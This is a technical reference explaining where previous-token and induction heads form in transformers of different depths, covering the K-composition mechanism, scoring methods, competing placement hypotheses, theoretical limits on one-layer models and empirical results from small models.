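# Where previous-token and induction heads sit in transformers of different sizes

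## The two heads and three ways their layers could change with size

Previous-token heads and induction heads are two kinds of components in transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. Together they let a model continue a sequence that has already appeared in the same text. If an unusual surname has followed "Professor" once, they make the model more likely to produce that surname the next time "Professor" appears.

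Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how the pair operates in a two-layer model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads in models with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Two layers leave almost no room for variation in where the heads sit, but in a deeper model they might stay near the bottom, move up in proportion to the number of layers, or spread across more of the layers.

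### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has a few hundred entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at any position is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers so far have added there. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because every later layer can read what an earlier layer added, unless some layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

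Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. An ordinary layer also contains an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets, and the shares add up to 1. The head then adds information from each position, weighted by its share, to the residual stream at the current position. Where a head reads and what it copies depend on separate weights, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

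### How the pair continues a repeated sequence

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, as in [A][B] ... [A]. The pair of heads raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next.

First, a previous-token head at B's position attends to the position just before it and adds the identity of the token there, A, to the residual stream. The vector at B's position now encodes both that the token is B and that A came before it. The head does the same at every other position, whatever the tokens are.

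The induction head is in a later layer and acts at the second A. Its query there comes from the current token, A. Its keys come from the previous-token head's output, so the key at each position reflects the token one place earlier. The key at B therefore matches the query for A, so the induction head attends to B, and its OV circuit raises B's logit. Using an earlier head's output as part of a later head's keys is called K-composition. Without the one-place shift, the query would match the earlier A, and the head would copy A instead of B. When the text contains no earlier A, the head attends to the first token and has almost no effect.

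The previous-token head has to sit in an earlier layer than the induction head, because the heads in an ordinary layer run in parallel and cannot use one another's output.

Trained previous-token heads fit this account more closely than trained induction heads do. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested both in two-layer models and reported the result in a comment accompanying the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced each head's attention weights with idealized ones and compared the change in loss, the model's prediction error, with the change from removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference, while a simple induction pattern recovered about 65%. Matches on two tokens in a row, [A][B][C] ... [A][B], accounted for another 10%, and the idealized patterns missed the remaining quarter or so. After correcting a bug behind one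 of their diagrams, Elhage and colleagues found that two induction heads in their two-layer model relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, in addition to a previous-token head.

Building the circuit by hand gives another kind of evidence. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) wrote it into an otherwise random 12-layer model, using a few statistics measured on a trained model but none of that model's weights. After training on 30 million words of English, this model reached a median perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for a model that inherited its layers from an English-trained model and 88.4 for one that started from purely random weights. So the circuit alone helped about as much as inheriting trained layers, at least early in training. The advantage fades once an ordinary model forms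 its own heads.

### Two scores for finding the heads

Write $a_{i,j}$ for the share of attention that a head gives to position $j$ when it works at position $i$. The previous-token score on a text of $T$ tokens is the average share that goes to the position just before:

$$P = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} a_{i,i-1}$$

The sum starts at 2 because the first token has nothing before it.

For the induction score, researchers feed the model a run of $N$ random tokens and then the same run again. Random tokens matter because a head cannot do well on them through ordinary word statistics, such as which words tend to follow "Professor". If $k$ counts the tokens of the second run, the formula in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) comes to

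$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

Token $k$ of the second run is at position $N+k$. Its earlier copy is at position $k$, and the token after that copy is at $k+1$. The last token of the second run is excluded because the token after its earlier copy is the first token of the second run.

Take the sequence A B C D A B C D, so that $N=4$ and $T=8$, and two heads with invented attention weights:

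| Position | Token | Previous-token head: share on the position before | Induction head: share on the token after the earlier copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | – |
| 2 | B | 0.9 | – |
| 3 | C | 0.8 | – |
| 4 | D | 0.9 | – |
| 5 | A | 0.7 | 0.6 (on B, position 2) |
| 6 | B | 0.8 | 0.8 (on C, position 3) |
| 7 | C | 0.8 | 0.7 (on D, position 4) |
| 8 | D | 0.7 | outside the sum |

The previous-token head's seven shares add up to 5.6, so its previous-token score is 5.6/7 = 0.80. The induction head's score is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.70.

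Eight tokens are too few for a real test, because a head that spread its attention evenly over every position it could see would still get an induction score of about 0.17. Fittschen and colleagues used 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, which lowers the chance level to about 0.008. They counted a head as an induction head if its induction score was above 0.3, and as a previous-token head if its previous-token score was above 0.5.

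Studies score these heads in different ways. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, averaged scores over 1,000 sequences of 50 tokens repeated once, and took the top 2% of heads instead of setting a cut-off. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times for the induction score, which they call the prefix-matching score, and measured previous-token attention on ordinary training text. Their written method appears to contain a slip, because it gives the target as the token that *preceded* the earlier copy, while their definition of an induction head gives it as "the token which induction would suggest comes next". Scores are therefore safer to compare within a study than between studies, and the number of top heads that a study counts can also affect its findings.

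### What the scores leave out

An attention score depends only on a head's QK circuit, so it shows where the head attends but not what it contributes to the output. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head as one that attends to the right token and also copies it, meaning that the head's output raises that token's logit. They measure copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1.

In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads that score well on prefix matching and below zero on copying. Such a head attends to the token that should come next but does not promote it. It doesn't meet their definition of an induction head, though a survey that ranks heads by attention alone would count it as one. Because these heads appear only in the deeper models, counting them could distort the comparison between shallow and deep models.

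An experiment by Fittschen and colleagues shows the same gap inside a single model. They replaced the output of the MLP in layer 0 with a constant, its average. One induction head's score rose from 0.70 to 0.80, while the model's loss at copying worsened from 6.2 to 7.8. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traced induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, also found that a probe of prefix matching alone did worse than one that covers the whole head.

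Ablation, which means removing a head's output or replacing it with an average, directly tests how much the head contributes, though the result depends on the task. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads with high induction scores but spared the top function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task in the prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, this hurt accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples about as little as removing random heads did. But in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads on another measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. High induction scores are therefore good evidence of where heads with this attention pattern sit, but weak evidence of how important those heads are.

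### Layer number and relative depth

Elhage and colleagues number layers from 0, so the bottom layer of a 12-layer model is layer 0 and the top one is layer 11. Comparing models of different heights takes a second measure, relative depth. For layer $l$ in a model with $L$ layers it is

$$d = \frac{l}{L-1}$$

which runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Layer 5 of 12 has a relative depth of 5/11, or 0.45. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that take images as well as text read bar charts, uses the same formula and adds a caution: two layers at equal relative depth need not perform the same computation.

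Another convention is $(l+1)/L$, which gives the first layer a depth of $1/L$ instead of 0. It puts layer 5 of 12 at 0.50. The gap between the two conventions is $(1-d)/L$, so it is largest for early layers in shallow models. A head in layer 0 of a two-layer model has a relative depth of 0 by one formula and 0.5 by the other, while in a 48-layer model the gap for layer 0 is only 0.02. Previous-token heads in small models are the most affected, and anyone who mixes the conventions could see a trend with size even if the heads' relative depth hasn't changed.

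"Size" is also ambiguous, because ranking models by parameter count can give a different order from ranking them by layer count. Researchers often compare scales using Pythia, a family of open models whose dimensions Yin and Steinhardt list. The 410-million-parameter version has 24 layers, the 1-billion version has only 16, and the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion versions both have 32. The larger models that Olsson and colleagues studied, which range from 4 to 40 layers, have the same order by either measure, but their width grows in fixed proportion to their depth, so a trend across them could come from either width or depth.

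### Three hypotheses

One of the induction heads in Fittschen and colleagues' 12-layer model sits in layer 5. Where would its counterpart sit in a model with more layers?

*Proportional placement* is the hypothesis that a head type keeps the same relative depth in models of different sizes. The counterpart would stay at 0.45, near layer 10 of 24 or layer 21 of 48. Under *fixed placement*, it would stay at layer 5 however many layers the model has, so its relative depth would shrink in deeper models.

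| Layers in the model | Proportional placement: layer | Fixed placement: layer | Fixed placement: relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 10 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 36 | 16 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 48 | 21 | 5 | 0.11 |

*Spread placement* holds that heads of a given type occupy a larger share of the layers as models get deeper. Testing this requires the positions of the whole group, so a single head at layer 5 is not enough. An increase in the number of layers is not enough either, because proportional placement also predicts one. If induction heads occupy layers 4 to 6 of a 12-layer model, proportional placement puts them at roughly layers 17 to 26 of a 48-layer model, which is ten layers instead of three but still about a fifth to a quarter of the model. Spread placement predicts a wider band, such as layers 10 to 33, which is half the model.

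Work on whole layers gives some support to proportional placement. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, took two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and trained a linear map from every layer of the smaller to every layer of the larger. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, found something similar in small transformers trained on artificial languages. The ideal algorithm for their data takes seven steps in sequence, and when the transformer had more layers than that, the same profile stretched over the greater depth. Neither result establishes that a single type of head is placed proportionally, because a residual stream holds the output of every head and MLP so far, and it could map well between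 two models even if their previous-token heads were at different relative depths.

One reason to expect fixed placement is that the mechanism takes two steps whether the model has two layers or a hundred. Previous-token attention also needs very little from the layers below. In the model of Fittschen and colleagues, a previous-token head with a score of 0.99 sits in layer 1. The head depends on the constant that layer 0's MLP writes (zeroing that MLP's output cut the score to 0.03), but one layer is enough to supply that constant.

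Results from Pythia hint that induction heads spread across layers in larger models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) maps induction scores over all layers and heads. The 160-million-parameter model has one dominant head, in layer 8, while the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models have high scores scattered across layers, with no clearly dominant layer. In Qwen2.5 models the high scores stay in narrower bands, so the spread may depend on the model family rather than on size alone. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that larger Pythia models use more heads of the same kind for the same task, but this is weaker evidence of spread because the extra heads could all be in one narrow band of layers.

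The two head types need not follow the same rule. Previous-token heads could stay near the bottom while induction heads keep their relative depth, so the distance between them would grow with the model. Heads at layers 1 and 5 of a 12-layer model would then correspond to heads at layers 1 and 21 of a 48-layer model, and the gap would grow from 4 layers to 20. The gap in the larger model would be about 17 layers if both types kept their relative depth, and still 4 if both stayed at fixed layers.

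More than one hypothesis can also hold for a single head type. Induction heads at layers 4 to 6 of a 12-layer model have an average relative depth of 0.45. Induction heads spread evenly over layers 10 to 33 of a 48-layer model average 0.46. A study that reported only the average would find proportional placement and miss that the heads had spread out.

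## What theory requires of their order and what it leaves open

A head can compare two positions only by what the residual stream already contains at each of them, so a previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head that uses it. This is nearly the only constraint on where the two heads sit.

### Why the key at B must already contain A

Let $x_i$ be the vector at the current position and $x_j$ the vector at some earlier position when a layer begins. A head multiplies them by its query and key matrices, and its attention score is the dot product of the results:

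$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

A function called softmax then converts the scores at all positions into shares of attention. The score for position $j$ depends only on $x_i$ and $x_j$.

In layer 0, $x_j$ is the embedding of the token at $j$, plus a code for its position in some models. The score between the last A and B is therefore the same in the text [A][B] ... [A] as in the text [C][B] ... [A], so a head in layer 0 cannot favor B for following A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A initially share no information. A position code doesn't help, because it shows that B is, say, the twelfth token but not which token is eleventh.

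The induction head cannot get B by attending to the first A, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at the first A therefore never contains B, in any layer. A layer before the induction head has to move A's identity to B's position.

Elhage and colleagues found that heads in one-layer models learn cruder rules called "skip-trigrams", which have the form "if this token appeared earlier and that one is here now, raise the probability of a third". These rules interfere with each other because a head stores where to look separately from what to copy. For example, a head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" also promotes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". The rules come from the training text, so they don't help predict a repeated sequence of random tokens.

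### The K-composition term

Now put a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Write $e(t)$ for the embedding of token $t$, and mark each matrix with the head it belongs to. If the previous-token head gives all its attention to the preceding position, the vector at $j$ becomes

$$x_j = e(t_j) + W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\, e(t_{j-1})$$

where $W_V$ is the head's value matrix, which selects what to copy, and $W_O$ its output matrix, which writes the copy into the residual stream. The same happens at the current position $i$. Substituting both vectors into the induction head's score gives four terms, each of which compares a different pair of tokens:

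| Term | Token on the query side | Token on the key side |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | current token | attended token |
| K-composition | current token | token before the attended one |
| Q-composition | token before the current one | attended token |
| Both | token before the current one | token before the attended one |

Induction needs the K-composition term, which written out in full is

$$e(t_i)^\top \; W_Q^{\text{ind}\,\top} W_K^{\text{ind}} \; W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} \; e(t_{j-1})$$

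Read from right to left, the matrices copy the preceding token, make the copy part of a key, and compare that key with the query. If the four matrices together give a high score when the copied token matches the current one and a low score otherwise, attention scores peak at the position right after each earlier copy of the current token.

Suppose the text is A B C A, the K-composition term is 5 for a matching pair and 0 for any other, and all other terms are 0. At the last A, position 2 scores 5 because A came before B, and the other three positions score 0. Softmax gives B a share of $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or 0.98, of the attention. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a score of about 10.8 would give the same share.

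The previous-token head must also write A in a form that differs from A's own embedding. Otherwise the induction head could not distinguish "A came before this position" from "this position is A". In the two-layer construction in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the first head's value and output matrices map each embedding to a new vector, and the second head attends to positions that contain the new vector for the current token.

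Olsson and colleagues turned the K-composition term into a measurement. For each head, they computed the combined matrix with every head in every earlier layer and weighted each result by how strongly the earlier head attends to the previous token. They then added the weighted matrices and took the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is high when matching tokens raise the attention score. In their small models, it correlated well with the prefix-matching score, even though the trace comes largely from weights and the prefix-matching score comes from attention on random tokens.

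Elhage and colleagues point out that models whose residual stream carries position codes, such as GPT-2, can also perform induction in a second way. An earlier head at the second A can find the first A and copy its position, and a later head can then attend to the position after it. This also takes two layers in a fixed order, but the earlier head matches duplicate tokens and is not a previous-token head. An induction head therefore needs some earlier head to prepare the match, and a previous-token head is the simplest one that can.

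### How much one layer can do

The derivation above assumes that a head computes its queries and keys by multiplying matrices. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on this assumption. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. Their one-layer transformer may use any functions at all to encode tokens, to compute queries, keys and values, and to decode the output, and these functions may depend on position. That freedom covers an MLP after the attention heads, since an MLP processes one position at a time. What counts is the model's size: the number of heads $h$, the width $m$ and the number of bits of precision $p$. To be right on every sequence of $n$ tokens, even with an alphabet of three symbols, the model needs

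$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If Alice sends a single message and Bob cannot reply, the message must contain at least $k$ bits. Suppose that Alice holds 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third bit. Between them they write the sequence

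0 1 0 0 ? 0 0 1 ?

Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants, a zero before each of the others and a question mark at the end. The correct output at the final question mark is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants, 0.

In a single layer, each position adds a term to the head's output that depends only on that position's token and the final query. Alice can therefore add up the terms for the even positions without knowing Bob's index, and send Bob a weighted average and a total for each head. Her message takes some constant times $hmp$ bits. Bob adds the terms for the odd positions and computes the bit. Since no message shorter than $k$ bits can work, $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$, which is $(n-1)/2$.

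The proof would fail at this step if an earlier layer had a previous-token head, because the key at each of Alice's bits would then depend on the symbol Bob put before it, and Alice could no longer add up those terms alone. Sanford and colleagues note that with two layers, a constant number of heads, a constant width and a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ are enough.

The theorem concerns how the required layer size grows with context length, though, and it is weaker at realistic sizes than the paper's title suggests. A layer with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers has $hmp = 147{,}456$, far above the bound for a context of 1,024 tokens, so the theorem doesn't prove that a single layer of that size must fail at that length. The theorem also requires a correct answer on every possible sequence, while a language model can benefit from a head that is right most of the time.

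Training results are more discouraging for single layers. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) reports tests on associative recall, where a model must produce the value paired with a given key earlier in the sequence. One-layer transformers scored between 32% and 35% whether they had ten times the parameters, ten times the data, twice the training steps or all three. A second layer makes the solution available, but training found it in only two of four runs, which reached 98.9% and 99.7%. The other two stayed near 32%.

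*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) defines a task in which the model repeats the induction step $k$ times, starting each lookup from the result of the previous one. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", one step from the final *a* leads to *b*, and a second step from that *b* leads to *c*. Under a standard conjecture about parallel computation, the number of layers needed grows with $\log k$. This minimum depends on the number of chained lookups, so a single lookup needs at least two layers whether the model has 2 layers or 100.

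### Mixing neighboring keys removes the constraint

The need for two layers comes from the key at B, which has to reflect the token before B as well as B itself. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head has one extra trainable number $\alpha$, and its key at each position is a blend of that position's ordinary key and the one before:

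$$\hat{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. When the weight is near 0, the key at B is nearly A's key, so a single head can match A and copy B without relying on another layer.

Ordinary one-layer models in the study were barely better at predicting tokens late in a text than tokens early in it. With smeared keys, one-layer models did predict late tokens better than early ones, and models with two or more layers developed this advantage earlier in training than their ordinary counterparts. One would expect both changes if the extra layer had been needed only to shift the keys.

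Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, blend values as well as keys, and let the weights take any size:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$ gives induction, because the head then matches on the previous token's key and copies the current token's value. Xu and colleagues prove that one such layer of width $d$ can carry out their version of the induction task exactly. They also adapt a result from *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024), in which two ordinary layers of width $2d$ approximate the task. The double width leaves room to store A beside B. There is a small error because the first head's attention fades gradually with distance and so never falls entirely on the previous token. Both theorems describe constructions,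 so they don't prove that ordinary attention needs the extra width.

Xu and colleagues also trained models with about 20 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. Whenever a token reappeared in a sequence, the same token followed it as before. Models with one ordinary layer had difficulty learning this rule. Models with two ordinary layers learned it perfectly, as did models with one layer and KV shifting, which learned it much faster. Models with four ordinary layers learned no faster than those with two.

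Several other results also point to the one-token shift as what matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer*, give each head a trainable filter that mixes neighboring positions. They prove that delaying the keys by one token lets a single layer solve associative recall. They also prove that, in a version that filters the values, any layer that solves the task accurately enough must have learned a filter close to a pure one-token shift. In small one-layer models, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, found that mixing neighboring keys brought accuracy on an induction task to 0.949, while mixing neighboring queries left it below chance. Mixing the query at the second A adds information about what came before that A, which doesn't help the head find B.

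These architectures limit what a survey of heads can show. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) examined Based, a model that combines attention with short convolutions, which are filters over a few neighboring tokens. In Based, the convolution moves each key's information to its value, as a previous-token head does in an ordinary transformer. A search for previous-token heads in such a model could find none even though the model performs induction.

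Larger models make only partial use of the shortcut. In a 2.9-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained with KV shifting, 17 of the 128 key-value pairs favored the previous token's key and the current token's value, as induction requires. In another 102, the key and value came mainly from the same token. The model still averaged 38.6 on eight benchmarks, against 36.5 for an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. Each model was trained only once, but the result suggests that easier access to neighboring tokens is useful even with dozens of layers.

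### Why the two heads can sit far apart

In an ordinary transformer, the previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, but not necessarily the one just before it. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the output of a previous-token head in layer 1 is part of the vector at layer 2 and still part of it at layer 40. The K-composition term contains the same four matrices whether the induction head is in layer 2 or layer 40. Elhage and colleagues describe such products as "virtual weights" that directly connect any two layers, however far apart.

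Training might still favor a short gap between the two heads, for three reasons. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase what earlier layers wrote. Space in the stream is also scarce, since they estimate that the layers before the middle of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. And each layer rescales the vector before reading it, so a message of fixed size shrinks relative to the rest as other layers add more. None of these reasons sets a maximum gap, and a model could offset the rescaling with larger weights.

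In a model with $L$ layers, a previous-token head that feeds an induction head can be in any layer from 0 to $L-2$, and the induction head can be in any layer above it. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one such pair in layers 4 and 5 of the 12-layer version of GPT-2, but layers 0 and 11 would also satisfy the rule. Previous-token heads that serve other purposes are exempt and may sit above every induction head in the model. A looped model, which runs the same layers several times, could hold both heads in one layer, because the induction head can use the previous-token head's output from an earlier pass.

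The number of layer pairs that satisfy the rule is

$$\binom{L}{2} = \frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, so a model with $L$ layers has $L(L-1)/2$ possible pairs of layers. That is 1 pair for 2 layers, 66 for 12 and 1,128 for 48. The layers are adjacent in $L-1$ of these pairs, a share of $2/L$. This share falls from 100% in a 2-layer model to 17% in a 12-layer model and 4% in a 48-layer model. Finding the two heads in adjacent layers is therefore more informative in a deeper model.

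### What chance alone would produce

The following baseline is this reference's own illustration and not a published result. Suppose that training picked two different layers at random, with every pair equally likely, and put the previous-token head in the earlier one. The other $L-2$ layers fall into three groups: below both heads, between them and above both. By symmetry each group contains $(L-2)/3$ layers on average. Since layer numbers start at 0, the number of layers below the previous-token head is also its layer number, so the expected layers are

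$$E[\text{previous-token}] = \frac{L-2}{3}, \qquad E[\text{induction}] = \frac{2L-1}{3}$$

| Layers in the model | Previous-token head: expected layer | Relative depth | Induction head: expected layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 7.7 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 7.3 | 0.32 | 15.7 | 0.68 |
| 48 | 15.3 | 0.33 | 31.7 | 0.67 |

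From 12 layers upward, the average relative depths of the previous-token and induction heads barely change. Researchers who found these averages could conclude that the heads' positions scale with model depth, although the only rule is that the previous-token head comes before the induction head. Including shallow models adds a false trend, because the induction head's average relative depth falls from 1.00 to 0.70 between 2 and 12 layers.

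The one-third and two-thirds values depend on how the layers are drawn. If the previous-token head's layer were instead drawn at random from all but the last, and the induction head's layer were then drawn at random from those above it, the expected layers would be 5 and 8.5 of 12, or 23 and 35.5 of 48. These relative depths would be higher but again would hardly change with model size. Random placement tends to look proportional to the number of layers because it isn't tied to particular layer numbers.

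Heads can also end up spread across the layers by chance. If heads of one type fall at random depths, the distance from the lowest to the highest averages about half the model's depth for three heads and about 80% for nine. If researchers identify more induction heads in a larger model, those heads will therefore tend to span a larger share of its depth, even if they follow the same distribution as in a smaller model.

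Random placement would not put the heads at consistent depths across models. In the first version of the draw, the standard deviation of either head's position is about a quarter of the model's depth. Chance would therefore be a poor explanation if induction heads stayed within a few percent of the same relative depth across many models, or if previous-token heads stayed in the first few layers of models with 12, 24 and 48 layers. Finding both heads in the lower half of a model would also be some evidence against random placement, because only 24% of the possible pairs in a 48-layer model fall there.

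## Where the heads form in transformers of one to six layers

An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to contain both heads. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a two-layer attention-only transformer, which has no MLPs. One head in layer 0 attended mainly to the previous token, and less strongly to the current token and the token two back. Several heads in layer 1 were induction heads that relied on the layer 0 head's output.

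In the two-layer model, the previous-token head had a relative depth of 0 and the induction heads had a relative depth of 1, the only order two layers allow. This result therefore can't distinguish between proportional, fixed and spread placement, which differ only in deeper models. In a six-layer model, induction heads would be in layer 5 if relative depth carried over, or in layer 1 if layer number did. Previous-token heads would be in layer 0 in both cases.

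One-layer models never form induction heads, but they can form something close to a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues show a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current token or the previous one. Their models add position codes to the queries and keys, and the head can find the previous token from these codes alone. If $p_i$ is the code of position $i$, and moving back one position always rotates the code in the same way, then $p_{i-1} = R\,p_i$. The head's weights can then compare $R\,p_i$ with every $p_j$, and the score peaks at $j = i-1$. A one-layer model has no later head to use what this head copies, so the head must help the model's predictions directly. Some previous-token heads in deeper models may also have nothing to do with induction.

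### Induction heads in models of up to six layers

Olsson and colleagues trained two series of models with one to six layers, one attention-only and the other with MLPs. Every model had 12 heads per layer and a width of 768, and was trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text, books and code. Induction heads appeared after 1 to 3 billion tokens.

In the attention-only models, the induction heads formed in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they formed more in the second-to-last layer.

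| Layers in the model | Attention-only: main layer | Relative depth | With MLPs: main layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 4 | 3 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.80 |

Olsson and colleagues describe the shift only for five and six layers, so two rows have dashes. The entry for the two-layer model with MLPs follows from the rule that an induction head needs an earlier layer.

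Fixed placement fits these models poorly, because the layer number of the induction heads rose with the number of layers in both series instead of staying at 1. The attention-only models don't support spread placement either, because a single layer is half of a two-layer model but only a sixth of a six-layer one.

Proportional placement fits better, but so does a rule that the hypotheses leave out, that induction heads stay a fixed distance from the top. The two rules make the same prediction in the attention-only models. In the models with MLPs, a head that always sat in the second-to-last layer would have a relative depth of 0.75 with five layers, 0.80 with six and 0.97 with 40. A head that kept a relative depth of about 0.78 would be near layer 30 of 40. Six layers are too few to separate these rules, and neither extends to the 24- and 40-layer models that Olsson and colleagues studied,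 where most induction heads are in the lower half.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the attention-only result. If training picked a random pair of layers and put the induction head in the later one, the head would land in the last layer with probability $2/L$. For models with two to six layers, the probability that this happens every time is

$$1 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{4} \times \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.04$$

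The evidence for a shift in the models with MLPs is weaker. The same random draw would put the induction head in the second-to-last layer in 3 of 10 cases with five layers and 4 of 15 with six, so both would happen together about 8% of the time. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once on this data. They also trained a second set of models on internet books alone, which could serve as a check, but their account of where the heads form doesn't mention those models.

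The two series also show why parameter count is a poor guide to placement. An MLP of the usual size has twice as many parameters as the attention heads in its layer, so a two-layer model with MLPs has about as many non-embedding parameters as a six-layer attention-only model, roughly 14 million at this width. Induction heads can only form in layer 1 of the two-layer model, but they formed in layer 5 of the six-layer model.

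Olsson and colleagues give the layers of the induction heads but not those of the previous-token heads. In the six-layer attention-only model, a previous-token head that feeds layer 5 could be in any layer from 0 to 4, so the series can't show whether the distance between the two types of head grows with depth.

A few heads in the six-layer models also don't have the effects expected from their scores. In the attention-only model, removing one head that is not an induction head had much the same effect as removing an induction head. In the model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the advantage on late tokens in the opposite direction from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either head. The layers in the table may therefore not be exactly the ones that matter most for predicting repeated text.

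### Why MLPs might move the heads

Olsson and colleagues don't explain why the two series differ, so the reasons below are conjecture.

In an attention-only model, a head in the last layer can affect only the output, while a head in an earlier layer can also prepare information for later heads. An induction head that copies a token straight to the output doesn't need later heads, so it can work just as well in the last layer. It can also use the most earlier heads there. With 12 heads per layer, a head in layer 5 has 60 heads below it, while a head in layer 1 has 12. This could matter because some induction heads match several tokens in a row, which takes more preparation than matching one.

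MLPs could change this by doing part of the preparation themselves, so that good keys and queries are ready a layer sooner. They might also make it useful to process the induction head's output further, for example by lowering the probability of a copied word that doesn't fit the grammar of the new sentence. Similarly, Olsson and colleagues suggest that later layers in their 40-layer model need to process the output of a head that helps with translation.

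The second explanation is incomplete. Each layer runs its attention heads before its MLP, so even an induction head in the last layer has one MLP after it. A need for later processing therefore doesn't by itself explain why the head forms one layer earlier. Either one MLP is not enough, or the last layer's heads are more useful for something else, perhaps combining the copied token with other evidence.

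### How well two heads account for induction

Redwood Research's experiments suggest that induction in a two-layer model involves more than one previous-token head and one induction head. This may help explain why induction heads don't appear until layer 5 in a six-layer model.

In the replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Redwood's two-layer attention-only models had the same layout as Elhage and colleagues' model, and many had only one head of each type. Idealized attention accounted for nearly all of the previous-token head's effect on the loss, but a simple induction pattern accounted for only about 65% of the induction head's effect. The induction head also did some fuzzy copying, raising the probability of words similar in meaning to the one it attended to.

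That test replaced a head's attention pattern but did not show which inputs had produced the pattern. Redwood later tested the inputs with causal scrubbing. In this method, researchers state which inputs each part of a head should need, give those inputs the real text and the rest an unrelated text, and measure how much of the head's benefit remains.

They used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, one of them a previous-token head in layer 0 and two of them induction heads in layer 1. On tokens where induction was especially likely to help, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads worked entirely from an unrelated text. The difference, 0.053, counts as 100% in the results:

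| Part of the induction heads | Only input that the simple account allows | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The attended token | 90% |
| Keys | The previous-token head's copy of the token before | 79% |
| Queries | The current token | 51% |
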